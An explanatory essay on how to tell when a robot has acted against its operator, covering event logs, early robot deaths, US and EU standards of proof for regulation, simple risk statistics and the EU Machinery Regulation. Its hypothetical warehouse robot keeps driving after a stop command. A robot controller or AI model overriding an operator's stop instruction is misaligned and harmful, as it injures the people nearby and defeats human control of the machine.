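# Regulating Robots That May Act Against Their Operators, and How the Risk Is Proved

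## What it means for a robot to act against its operator

Autonomy risk is the risk that a robot's own control decisions, rather than a broken part or a human command, make it act against its operator's instructions or safety. The operator is whoever commands, supervises or works with the robot at the time. Industrial robots entered American factories in 1961, and for decades most worked behind fences, repeating programmed movements. Robots now also work close to people in warehouses, hospitals, homes and streets, often with software that selects their movements from moment to moment.

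Here, a robot's "decision" is the movement its control software produces from commands and sensor readings. The word implies nothing about wishes or awareness. Claims that a robot has made a decision against its operator are hard to judge, because a movement looks the same from outside whatever produced it.

### Four causes behind one movement

Suppose a robot arm swings towards a technician who has just told it to hold still. The cause may be a fault, such as a stuck valve, a broken cable, or a crash or coding mistake in the control program. Human error could produce the same movement if the technician pressed the wrong button, or if someone steering the arm from a distance (teleoperation) made a mistake, which a bystander could take for the machine's choice. A third party may have jammed the radio link or broken into the software. Autonomy risk covers only a fourth possibility, that the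 control software ran as its makers built it, received the command and selected a movement that contradicted it.

There is no sharp line between software faults and contrary decisions. If a memory error erases the stop command before the planning program reads it, that is a fault, because the software has departed from its design. If the designers ranked "clear the junction" above "stop", a robot that clears the junction after being told to stop is working as designed but against the operator's instruction. Causes can also combine, as when a dirty sensor feeds false readings to a planner that then works correctly on them.

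### A warehouse robot that does not stop

In a hypothetical case, a wheeled robot is carrying shelving through a warehouse when a worker presses "stop" on her handheld terminal at 14:03:07. The robot keeps rolling for six seconds and crushes her foot against a rack. The warehouse has a ceiling camera, a wireless network and a contractor in another city who can steer a robot when it gets stuck.

An investigator would first ask for the event log, the machine's own record of commands, sensor readings, software state and movements. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a device that records such a log, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. The standard is for robots that interact with people, and its fields suit the warehouse well. They include the text command, each motor's commanded and actual positions,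 the Wi-Fi status, camera frames, and a code for each decision with the reason for it.

With these records, the investigator can trace the stop command from the terminal to the wheels. If the command is in the terminal's log but not the robot's, it was lost on the way, and the radio record should show a weak or broken link at 14:03. If the command arrived and the controller commanded zero speed but the wheels kept turning, the fault is in the brakes or the motor drive. If the controller kept commanding movement after the stop command arrived, the movement came through the software, and the investigator needs more records. The contractor's session log shows whether a human was steering. Comparing the installed software with the manufacturer's release shows whether anyone had altered it. Engineers can then run the same version on the recorded sensor data to see whether it produces the same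 movement.

| Cause | Records that would point to it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A radio dropout at 14:03; a demand for zero speed while the wheels turned; a crash entry in the software log | A healthy radio link; wheels that followed the controller's demands; no crash and no known bug in that version |
| Human error | No stop command in the terminal's log, or one for a different robot; video of the worker pressing another button; steering commands from the contractor | A stop command with the right robot's number; no remote session open at the time |
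| Interference | An unknown login; software that differs from the manufacturer's release; signs of jamming | Matching software; no unexplained connections; a clean radio record |
| Contrary decision | Receipt of the stop command, a demand for speed after it, a decision code for continuing, and the same result on replay | A demand for zero speed after the stop command; another cause that fully accounts for the movement |

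Proving a contrary decision requires the most complete records, because the investigator has to show that the software produced the movement and that nothing else did. Even if only the contractor's session log is missing, the remaining records may fit a contrary decision and carelessness by the contractor equally well.

Real logs may fall short of this. The draft by Winfield and colleagues requires the operational record to contain little more than the time and a checksum (a short code for detecting altered data). The command, motor positions, decision code and robot's version number are all optional. The recorder overwrites its oldest entries when its storage fills up, so the decisive seconds may be lost before an investigator retrieves them. The draft also includes a separate field for the robot's clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. In the warehouse, a difference of a few seconds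 could make the stop command appear to come after the injury. The proposed checksum is non-cryptographic, so it would catch accidental corruption but would not prevent someone from editing a record and computing a new code to match.

### Why learned controllers make a contrary decision harder to exclude

In a hand-written controller, an engineer can find the line where a stop command sets the speed to zero and check whether any later line can raise it again. If none can, and the program ran without error, the engineer can rule out a decision by the controller to override the command. A learned controller has no such line to check, because its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted through training on examples or by trial and error. The EU Machinery Regulation calls behaviour that arises this way "self-evolving behaviour", but does not define the term.

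Several of the investigator's tools become less useful as a result. The log may record the controller's output but not the reason for it. Replay still works if the log preserved every input and the manufacturer kept the exact version of the network, but small differences in timing or sensor noise can change the output. Tests cover only a sample of situations, which may not include the one that led to the accident. It is also harder to tell a fault from a contrary decision, because nobody wrote down, step by step, what the network should do in each situation. An engineer may call an output a training flaw while a journalist calls the same output disobedience.

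Designers can avoid much of this by keeping the emergency stop independent of the controller. An emergency stop is a safety function, meaning that its failure would increase the risk to people. If it cuts the motor power through its own circuit, no output of a learned controller can keep the wheels driving, and a robot that drives on after someone has pressed the button has a fault in that circuit. In the invented warehouse, a contrary decision is possible only because the worker sent her command over the wireless network to the same software that steers the robot.

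### The first robot deaths

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old employee at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, is the first person known to have been killed by a robot. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he entered the third level of a robotic storage area on January 26, 1979 (other accounts give January 25) to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. His estate sued Litton, the system's manufacturer, for negligent design and failure to warn of foreseeable dangers. The family claimed that the robot lacked safety mechanisms and did not even make a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury found Litton liable for negligence and for breach of implied warranty, the unwritten promise that goods are fit for their purpose, and awarded $10 million.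 Litton then settled with the estate without admitting fault.

Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had not put Williams through Litton's training and had let him enter the racks with the lockout system off. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim. It held that a company that has paid to settle a claim about its own active fault cannot recover the money from the worker's employer unless the employer had expressly agreed to cover it. Ten years of litigation thus dealt with design, warnings, training, lockout and contract wording, and the court described the machine's part in the death only with the phrase "malfunctioning robotic machine".

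Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on July 4, 1981, while checking a malfunctioning robot at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the robot's power, but he jumped over the barrier and then apparently started the robot by accident. It pinned him against a neighbouring machine, and his co-workers did not know how to stop it. The regional labour standards bureau concluded that workers were not familiar enough with the robots and that the robots were not regulated enough. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around the two that remained.

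If someone switched the robot on by accident and it ran through its movements with Urada in the way, that would explain everything in the bureau's reported findings. *On Robots Killing People* (2023), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, repeats a different account from a 2013 book by the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy, in which the robot determined "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat". Nothing in the bureau's reported findings supports that account, and the essay itself later classes the early deaths as malfunctions.

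In July 1984, an experienced die-cast operator in Michigan died after a hydraulic robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole" and kept pressing on his chest. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports an investigation of the death for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency for workplace safety research. Co-workers tried several times to free him with the robot's handheld control and failed, but the director of manufacturing succeeded with a control from another robot. An onlooker might easily have thought the robot was holding on to its victim and ignoring commands. According to the investigators, it was still trying to complete its programmed path, a 27-step cycle that took about a minute. A defective handheld control, or co-workers' unfamiliarity with it, would explain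 the failed attempts.

Sanderson and colleagues thought that the man's behaviour may have been the main factor, since his trainers and fellow workers had warned him against entering while the robot ran. They also faulted the workplace, because the safety rails left gaps 32 and 19 inches wide and the pole meant to restrain the arm had created the place where the arm could crush someone. The victim had called his robot "Robby", and they noted that workers may come to see robots as more than machines.

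### Why courts seldom ask what a machine intended

A machine has no assets to compensate a victim's family, and a penalty would not deter it. Neither side in a lawsuit could prove that a transfer vehicle had a state of mind, but they can prove facts about the people and companies around it. Before an accident, safety regulators deal mainly with hazard and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a one-ton vehicle moving between racks. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A fence lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

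After an accident, a claim against the manufacturer often depends on whether the robot had a defect, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, although the exact test differs by country and statute. Courts also consider control, meaning who could have prevented the harm (Litton designed the system, and Ford decided who went into it), and foreseeability, meaning whether a careful company would have anticipated the danger. The burden of proof determines which side must prove such a fact, and how convincingly. In an ordinary American civil suit, the injured person must usually show that the fact is more likely than not to be true.

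*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) argues for a more direct approach and sets out three models of criminal liability. The first two trace liability to a person, either by treating the machine as a human offender's instrument or by holding liable the programmer or user who should have foreseen the offence as a natural consequence. The third would hold the AI entity itself liable, which requires some equivalent of a guilty mind. The retelling of Urada's death shows how freely an author can attribute one to a machine when nobody has examined the controller.

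A robot's decision to act against its operator can still matter a good deal in court, even if nobody claims the robot intended anything. The manufacturer may argue that it could not have foreseen what a learned controller would do. The injured person may answer that it was careless to sell a machine whose response to "stop" nobody could predict, or that such a machine is defective whatever its maker foresaw. The cause of the failure also determines the repair, since new brakes will not help if the planner ranks a delivery above a stop command.

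### Evidence, and what it can prove

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. In aviation, the law forbids using information from a major accident investigation to punish people or support legal claims. This encourages witnesses to speak openly, but it also means that an injured person who sues may have to obtain the evidence again by another route, often from the manufacturer.

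In the 1984 case, the NIOSH team arrived about a month after the accident and relied on a site survey, photographs and interviews. Witnesses can describe where people stood and what they pressed, but their surprise is weak evidence about the controller. A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents, which Winfield and colleagues cite, found that most involved a robot movement the worker did not expect, and that even a normal movement could surprise an inattentive operator. Logs can correct such impressions. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robotic frame. Others played investigators, who interviewed the victim and witnesses and weighed their testimony alongside the recorder's data.

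Experts can replay a log or take a brake apart, but they depend on getting the records from whoever holds them. Insiders, such as a company's safety engineers, may know of tests and warnings that no outsider has seen, but may also have a grievance or a stake in a lawsuit. Video, including the recent clips of humanoid robots striking people, captures movement and timing but seldom the command that came before. In a staged test, researchers try to bring out a behaviour and see whether it appears.

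These kinds of evidence support claims of different strength. One sound staged test is enough to show that a behaviour can happen, but an investigator needs the records of a particular warehouse injury to determine whether that behaviour caused it. A reported event remains an unverified incident until an independent body has confirmed that it took place and what caused it, even if a video of it has been widely watched.

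Measuring how often something happens requires counting both the events and the opportunities for them. Suppose engineers send the warehouse robot 300 stop commands and it obeys every one. If its true failure rate were 1 in 100, it would still obey all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore makes failure rates much above 1 in 100 implausible, but it provides little evidence for or against a rate of 1 in 1,000. The result applies only to conditions like those of the test.

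Counts of robot-related deaths are unreliable. The CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* called the 1984 death the first documented one of its kind in the United States, although Williams had died more than five years earlier and a jury had already awarded his family $10 million. NIOSH found 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015, according to Winfield and colleagues, while the essay on Schneier on Security gives 41 for 1992 to 2017. The longer period has fewer deaths, so the two counts must use different definitions or methods.

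Figures with a denominator are even rarer. Sweden had about one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. A study of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration found 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million robotic surgeries between 2000 and 2013, or about 8 per 100,000, though the robots did not necessarily cause these deaths. None of these figures separates contrary decisions from faults, human error and interference, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate for autonomy risk.

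## How much evidence a regulator needs before it may act

A regulator that orders a robot off the market must expect the manufacturer to challenge the order in court, where judges will ask what evidence supported it. Some of the best-known rulings on how much evidence is enough come from disputes over truck wheels, a solvent, house insulation and animal feed. Each ruling interprets a particular statute, so most of what follows about robots is analogy. Robots do fall under US statutes, though, with self-driving cars covered by vehicle safety law, warehouse robots by workplace law and household robots by consumer product law.

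### Broken wheels

General Motors (GM) fitted 810,000 three-piece wheels to about 200,000 pickup trucks of the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some of the wheels broke. In 1968 the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, and in 1970 it ordered GM to notify owners of a defect. GM refused, blaming owners who had overloaded their trucks with heavy campers. The government went to court with sworn statements from 160 owners who together reported 436 broken wheels, or about 1 in 1,860 of those fitted. A statistician projected that statements from all the owners known to have reported failures would have raised the count to 1,503.

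In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reversed a trial judge who had ruled for the government without a trial. The judge had reasoned that a large number of failures is a defect whatever caused them. The appeals court still gave regulators a generous test, holding that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, which includes any misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee but excludes ordinary ageing and wear. A significant number is one that is more than trivial, judged by the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and how much the part matters to safety. It need not be a substantial percentage of the parts produced.

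The government does not have to show why a part failed if the part should last as long as the vehicle. Once the government has proved a significant number of failures, the manufacturer must prove that owners abused the vehicles in ways it could not have foreseen. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the government would otherwise have to prove, for every broken wheel, that nobody had ever grossly overloaded the truck. GM had a right to a trial on its defence because some owners' statements described very heavy loads, including a truck that weighed 9,700 pounds in total when the proper maximum was between 5,500 and 6,700. The government must also show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, but nobody disputed that a collapsing wheel does.

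A regulator with this test would not have to explain what happened inside a robot's neural network. If enough robot arms had struck enough people in ordinary use, the manufacturer would have to prove gross misuse. A worker reaching past a slow arm to clear a jam would probably not qualify as gross misuse.

Later rulings kept the 1975 test but weakened the analogy. A majority of the same court sided with the government in a 1977 case about steering arms, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, and a trial court restated the test in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). But the government lost the 1987 case, in which it claimed that the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars locked and caused skids. On appeal, in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the judges agreed that the government had not shown a defect across the whole class of cars. They called circumstantial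 evidence of poor performance "starkly different" from a record of many broken wheels.

A robot that acts against its operator may show no defect afterwards. An arm that struck someone may pass every inspection the next day, much as a car may look the same after a skid whether the cause was a bad brake or a wet road. A regulator would need event logs to prove what happened, whereas a cracked wheel is proof in itself.

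### Benzene and "significant risk"

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, decided in 1978 to cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, but there was little evidence that it did so near the old limit. A Dow Chemical study of 594 workers had found three leukaemia deaths when 0.2 were expected, and none of the three men appeared to have worked with more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because the men had probably handled other suspect chemicals and no leukaemia deaths had turned up among workers with much higher exposures.

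OSHA relied instead on its general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, OSHA assumed that no exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and it set the benzene limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet. OSHA estimated that compliance would require about $266 million in capital investment and reduce benzene exposure for 35,000 employees.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Only four of the nine justices supported the lead opinion, one of them in part, but people still cite its test. Under that test, a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. OSHA had to show, on substantial evidence, that long-term exposure at the existing limit "at least more likely than not" posed such a risk. The opinion sets no numerical threshold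 but gives two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal might well be.

The justices denied that this would force OSHA to wait for deaths. The agency does not need anything close to scientific certainty, and courts should allow it some leeway where knowledge is incomplete. It can also require monitoring and medical tests at exposure levels it has provisionally accepted, and tighten the limit if the results show its assumptions were wrong.

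Under workplace law, the benzene ruling prevents a regulator from presuming every learned controller dangerous until its manufacturer proves otherwise. That presumption would repeat OSHA's reasoning about benzene. Nobody can prove that a learned controller will never move after a stop command, but the difficulty of proving safety is not evidence of a significant risk. OSHA would need at least a rough estimate of how often the robots make dangerous movements, perhaps from tests, near misses or similar machines. Mandatory event logs on robots that it had provisionally accepted would serve the same purpose as the medical tests in the benzene case.

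A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether OSHA must also weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, a question the benzene case had left open. The Court upheld OSHA's cotton dust limits without requiring that comparison. The main requirement was still a finding of significant risk, and an agency that makes that finding can demand as much protection as is feasible.

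### House insulation and the trouble with complaints

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. More than 500,000 homes already contained it, and residents had sent the agency about 1,600 complaints of breathing trouble, irritation and nausea, according to CPSC's *Commission To Propose a Ban of Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation*.

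Besides complaints, the agency had formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, which averaged 0.08 ppm over nine years, compared with 0.03 ppm in 103 homes without the foam. It also had a laboratory study in which researchers exposed 240 rats to an average of 14.3 ppm, and 103 of the rats developed nasal cancers. A computer model combined the two and predicted that nine years in an insulated home would add a cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million.

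In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, struck down the ban, objecting mainly to the data used in the model. Of the 1,164 homes, 827 belonged to people who had complained, so the sample could not represent the average home. A Canadian study in the record found 0.054 ppm in insulated homes that had been the subject of inquiries, 0.040 ppm in randomly selected insulated homes and 0.034 ppm in homes without the foam. The foam therefore appeared to add 0.020 ppm in the first group but only 0.006 ppm in the random sample, although the CPSC objected that the study had ignored the age of the insulation.

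The judges also refused to accept a precise cancer estimate that depended on one experiment, since 20 more or fewer rats with tumours would have changed it drastically. They agreed that the complaints of irritation "do identify a real problem" but found that the complaints did not show how likely irritation was. The likelihood mattered because, under consumer product law, a risk is unreasonable only if the severity of the injury, multiplied by its likelihood, outweighs the harm that the regulation does to manufacturers and consumers.

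A file of customer complaints about household robots, or a collection of alarming videos, would have the same weakness as the data from the complaint homes. Staged tests resemble the rat study because someone must still work out what a result under extreme conditions implies for ordinary use. The Fifth Circuit wanted measurements from randomly selected homes as well, though it did not call the other evidence worthless. For robots, the equivalent would be logs from a random sample of machines in normal service.

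The CPSC asked for a rehearing because, it said at the time, the court had made significant errors of fact and law. The ban ended when the Solicitor General, who decides which cases the federal government takes to the Supreme Court, declined to pursue this one. According to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, he wrote that his decision did not reflect disagreement with the merit of the ban. In October 1983 the agency still considered the foam hazardous (CPSC, 1983) and turned to monitoring its production and sales.

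### Antibiotics and the precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a potentially serious harm before science has established how real or severe it is. The EU's leading case on the principle's limits concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. Pfizer Animal Health was the only producer. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew permission to use virginiamycin in feed, even though the EU's advisory committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health.

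Pfizer sued, and the president of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, reasoning that economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). Three years later, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims. On the same day, the same chamber upheld a ban on another antibiotic in a parallel case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002).

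Under the ruling, EU institutions may act without conclusive evidence that the risk is real and before the harm appears. But they must first carry out a scientific risk assessment. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case law, quotes the judgment as ruling out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The court let the Council depart from its advisers' conclusion because the Council had other scientific material to rely on.

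Later cases have kept this structure. *Case Law*, a summary of pesticide rulings published by the law firm Cuatrecasas, repeats the rule against acting on purely hypothetical risks. It adds that authorities may not require proof that no risk exists before lifting a measure, since nobody can supply such proof.

A robot manufacturer could not defeat an EU measure of this kind merely by pointing out that its machines had hurt nobody so far. Nor could an authority restrict them because a learned controller might, in principle, do anything. It would need a scientific account of the danger, such as repeated tests in which the controller raised its speed after a stop command, and an assessment of who would be standing nearby. (For machinery, EU law also sets its own criteria for listing risky categories.)

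### When a technology is too new for accident data

American and European law differ less than their reputations suggest. Under both, a regulator may act before anyone dies but may not demand zero risk or rely on conjecture. The two differ in how much a regulator must know about the likelihood of harm. OSHA must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists, and the CPSC must be able to weigh the likelihood of injury against the burden of its rule. An EU institution may act while scientists still disagree about whether the danger is real, as long as it has evidence of the danger.

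The American demand for evidence protects against expensive rules that prevent very little harm. The U.S. Supreme Court worried that OSHA's policy would reach thousands of suspect substances, however small the exposure. Every learned controller has some chance of making a bad movement, so a regulator that could act on any risk could restrict any of them. People could die as a result if the robots had taken over more dangerous work, such as tending a die-casting machine.

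However, proof that harm is likely is hardest to get when a product is new, and requiring it can reward a manufacturer for not investigating the risk. The foam ban failed after a six-year investigation, even though the regulator had far more data than it is likely to have about a robot in its first year on sale. Meanwhile, residents lived with whatever risk there was. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law review comment, called the benzene ruling "lengthy and confusing" and a major setback for OSHA. Regulators can reduce the problem by making companies report incidents, as NHTSA does for crashes of automated vehicles.

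Precaution makes most sense where the harm would spread or could not be undone. Antibiotic resistance fits that description. But when a robot arm strikes a worker, people can see the injury at once, and the manufacturer can withdraw the software the same day. This weakens the case for precaution with robots, unless one faulty update reaches thousands of them overnight.

The main objection to precaution is that the line between a supported suspicion and a conjecture is vague, so officials may draw it wherever is politically convenient. Pfizer, for example, lost its case even though the EU's own committee had seen no immediate risk. People who want more protection also have a complaint. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle* argues that the court applies a quantitative threshold when someone challenges an EU regulatory act as too lax. The article considers this legally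 sound but untrue to the principle.

The choice depends on which mistake would be worse and how quickly anyone would notice it. The American approach of waiting for evidence is much less dangerous when a regulator can read a robot's logs every week. If the manufacturer doesn't share the logs, the regulator may not have enough evidence to act until someone is seriously injured.

### Ten thousand robot-years without a serious injury

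Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 robot-years, such as 5,000 robots working for two years, with no serious injuries. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate *r* per robot-year, the probability of a clean record is e^(−10,000*r*). That probability falls to 5% when 10,000*r* is about 3, since −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 per 10,000 robot-years. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three": divide 3 by the number of trials or years. The same arithmetic applies to the 300 obeyed stop commands.

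The bound is only an upper limit. The true rate could be close to zero or 2 per 10,000. At the higher rate, a fleet of 100,000 robots would seriously injure about 20 people a year. A manufacturer that wanted to claim a rate below 1 per 100,000 would need about 300,000 robot-years without an injury. The Fifth Circuit recognised this limitation when the foam industry cited studies of 10,000 workers that had found no significant increase in cancer. At a risk of 51 in a million, those workers would have had about half an extra case in total, so the lack of a significant increase was weak evidence of safety.

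Even the ceiling holds only if reporting is complete and the robots do comparable work throughout. A robot that spends most of the year in its charging dock adds a full robot-year to the total but very little evidence. Software updates matter more. If the manufacturer installed a new controller for the last 1,000 robot-years, that controller's clean record supports a ceiling no lower than 3 per 1,000 robot-years.

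Now suppose three people report that a robot struck them during the same 10,000 robot-years, and nobody can explain why. If the reports are true and complete, the best estimate is 3 strikes per 10,000 robot-years, with a 95% upper bound of about 7.8. If the true rate were below about 0.8, three or more strikes would occur less than 5% of the time. These figures are for strikes of any severity, so if nobody suffered a serious injury, the earlier ceiling for serious injuries still holds. The strikes could also have come from faults, human error or interference, so the rate of contrary decisions could still be zero.

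The table applies the four legal tests to this one fleet.

| Test | No serious injury | Three unexplained strikes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle defect (*General Motors*) | No record of failures to support a recall, though inspection or testing could still reveal a defect | Grounds to investigate, but a thin basis for a fleet-wide defect without logs or a broken part |
| Workplace risk (benzene) | Leaves room for a significant risk but does not show one | A first estimate of likelihood, which matters if such strikes can cause serious harm |
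| Consumer product risk (*Gulf South*) | No likelihood of injury to weigh against the cost of a rule | A likelihood of being struck, but the severity remains unknown |
| EU precaution (*Pfizer*) | Neither clears the robot nor justifies restricting it | Supports restrictions if a scientific assessment shows how the robot could cause such strikes |

The ceiling of 3 serious injuries per 10,000 robot-years may not be enough on its own for a US agency to regulate. Over a 40-year career beside one robot, that rate would add up to a risk of about 1.2%, well above the one in a thousand that the U.S. Supreme Court used as an example. But "up to 3 in 10,000" has the same form as the CPSC's "up to 51 in a million", which the Fifth Circuit found gave the court no basis for review. The three strikes are better evidence because they support an estimate as well as a ceiling. The fleet records also supply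 the denominator for that estimate, which complaints alone never do.

The most useful next step would be to find out which software the three robots were running. Suppose all three strikes happened in the first 500 robot-years after an update. The rate for the new version would be 60 per 10,000 robot-years. If the update had made no difference, the chance of all three falling in that 5% of the record would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. That would be strong evidence against the update even if nobody could explain what the controller had done, as long as the investigator had not tried dozens of other groupings first. The manufacturer may be the only one with the update dates.

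## The EU Machinery Regulation and machines that change their own behaviour

Manufacturers must show that machinery is safe before they sell it in the EU, so the law can deal with a robot's risks before the robot has hurt anyone. From 20 January 2027, the rules will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Robots supplied before that date can stay on the market under the old directive. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, describes the regulation's treatment of robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour as a central feature.

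### Who checks a robot before sale

Manufacturers show that a machine meets the safety requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. For most machines, the manufacturer does this alone and then attaches the CE mark. Annex I lists the exceptions. Part B covers 19 categories, including circular saws, metal presses and devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they have followed European standards that cover every relevant requirement. Part A covers six categories for which the assessment must always involve a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved for the task. The notified body may examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit.

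Four of the Part A categories are conventional hardware, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body has to assess only that system.

A robot whose learned controller chooses every step and grasp may therefore need no outside assessment. Suppose a neural network controls how a humanoid robot walks and lifts boxes, while a conventional laser scanner stops the robot when someone comes too close. The network performs no safety function, so the robot falls outside Part A and the manufacturer can certify it alone. Unless the Commission added this kind of robot to the list, no notified body would have to assess the network, which is the software most likely to make the robot act against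 its operator.

### Machines outside the Regulation

The Regulation does not cover weapons, machines specially designed for military or police purposes, or motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules. It also excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use, so a university's experimental robot arm need not meet its requirements. A four-legged robot sold to both builders and soldiers was not specially designed for the army, so the civilian version would probably be covered.

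Household appliances for domestic use are also excluded if they fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A manufacturer might argue that a humanoid robot built only for the home is a household appliance, although lawmakers probably meant the exclusion for appliances like washing machines.

Under Article 4(2), national authorities may not prevent a company from displaying a non-compliant machine at trade fairs, exhibitions and demonstrations, provided that a visible sign states that the machine does not comply and is not for sale until it does. A company may therefore lawfully demonstrate an uncertified humanoid in front of a crowd. During demonstrations, "adequate measures" must protect people, but the article does not specify a distance, a barrier or a maximum speed.

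### How the Commission judges risk

When the Commission decides which categories belong in Annex I, Article 6(4) requires it to assess how serious a category's "inherent potential risk" is by combining the probability of harm with its severity. The Regulation gives no formula for combining them and no threshold at which a risk becomes serious.

The Regulation gives six criteria for assessing risk, without assigning each one to probability or severity. How badly a person would be hurt, whether the injury could heal and how many people it might affect mainly concern severity. How often and how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it, mainly concern probability. The nature of the hazard, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, affects both. For safety components, the Commission also considers how likely serious consequences would be if the component failed.

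Article 6(5) lists the evidence that the Commission must consider:

- signs that machines of this kind have caused harm in the past, during intended use or foreseeable misuse
- safety defects that authorities have found in products on the market
- known accidents and serious "close calls", including what happened in them
- data on accidents and damage to health for at least the preceding four years

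The Commission must also consider any other relevant information, so the list does not prevent it from using staged tests or a manufacturer's event logs. But Article 6 does not require manufacturers to supply either.

Under Article 6(7), a category belongs in Annex I if the Commission finds a serious inherent potential risk. It goes into Part A if at least one of four conditions also holds, and otherwise into Part B. Two of the conditions depend on experience: recurring serious accidents linked to risks that remain after protective measures, and repeated misapplication of the standards that market surveillance has failed to correct. The other two are a lack of standards covering the relevant requirements and, for new categories of machinery or technologies, "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods".

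The uncertainty condition means a manufacturer cannot avoid third-party assessment just because nobody yet knows how to measure its machine's risk. But the Commission must also find that the risk is serious before it can put a machine on the list. This fits the EU case law on precaution, under which authorities may act before the science is settled but not on conjecture.

If even one EU country tells the Commission that a category is wrongly listed or wrongly missing, the Commission must carry out the risk assessment immediately. It can then choose whether to propose a change to the list.

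### The accident data behind the list

National governments had to send the European Commission their first set of accident data by 20 July 2025 and must send new data every five years. Under the Commission's *Guidance to the Member States for the collection of the data* (2024), each set covers the five calendar years ending two years before it is due. The 2025 data therefore cover 2019 to 2023, when very few humanoid robots worked beside people. The next set, due in 2030, will cover 2024 to 2028. A government worried about a new kind of robot can raise its concern sooner, but the regular statistics will not help it much.

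Under the guidance, governments should count an accident only if it is "imputable" to the machine. This includes accidents that result from the machine's design or construction, even if the machine complied with the relevant standards. It also includes foreseeable operator errors and poor maintenance that followed from inaccurate instructions, but excludes accidents in which someone removed a protective guard. A death caused by a machine's decision to act against its operator would presumably count as a result of the design, and so would a death caused by a badly placed steel post that left a worker nowhere to escape. Both would go into the same yearly total, so the totals cannot provide a rate for autonomy risk.

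The guidance requires a government that reports no accidents to explain whether none happened or whether it has no data. The government can also describe the main scenarios and causes of close calls, in up to 500 words per category. It could include a robot that ignored a stop command and hit nobody, but only if someone had reported the incident to it.

The contractor analysing the data had to deal with inconsistent national figures, limited detail and different reporting methods, according to the draft minutes of a 27 April meeting (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). The data mostly describe accidents at work. The Commission tried to add accidents outside work from the European Injury Database, but the database's structure was incompatible, so injuries from household robots may be largely missing. The contractor also used production statistics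 and the EU's labour force survey, which might allow rough estimates of how many machines were in use and how many people worked near them.

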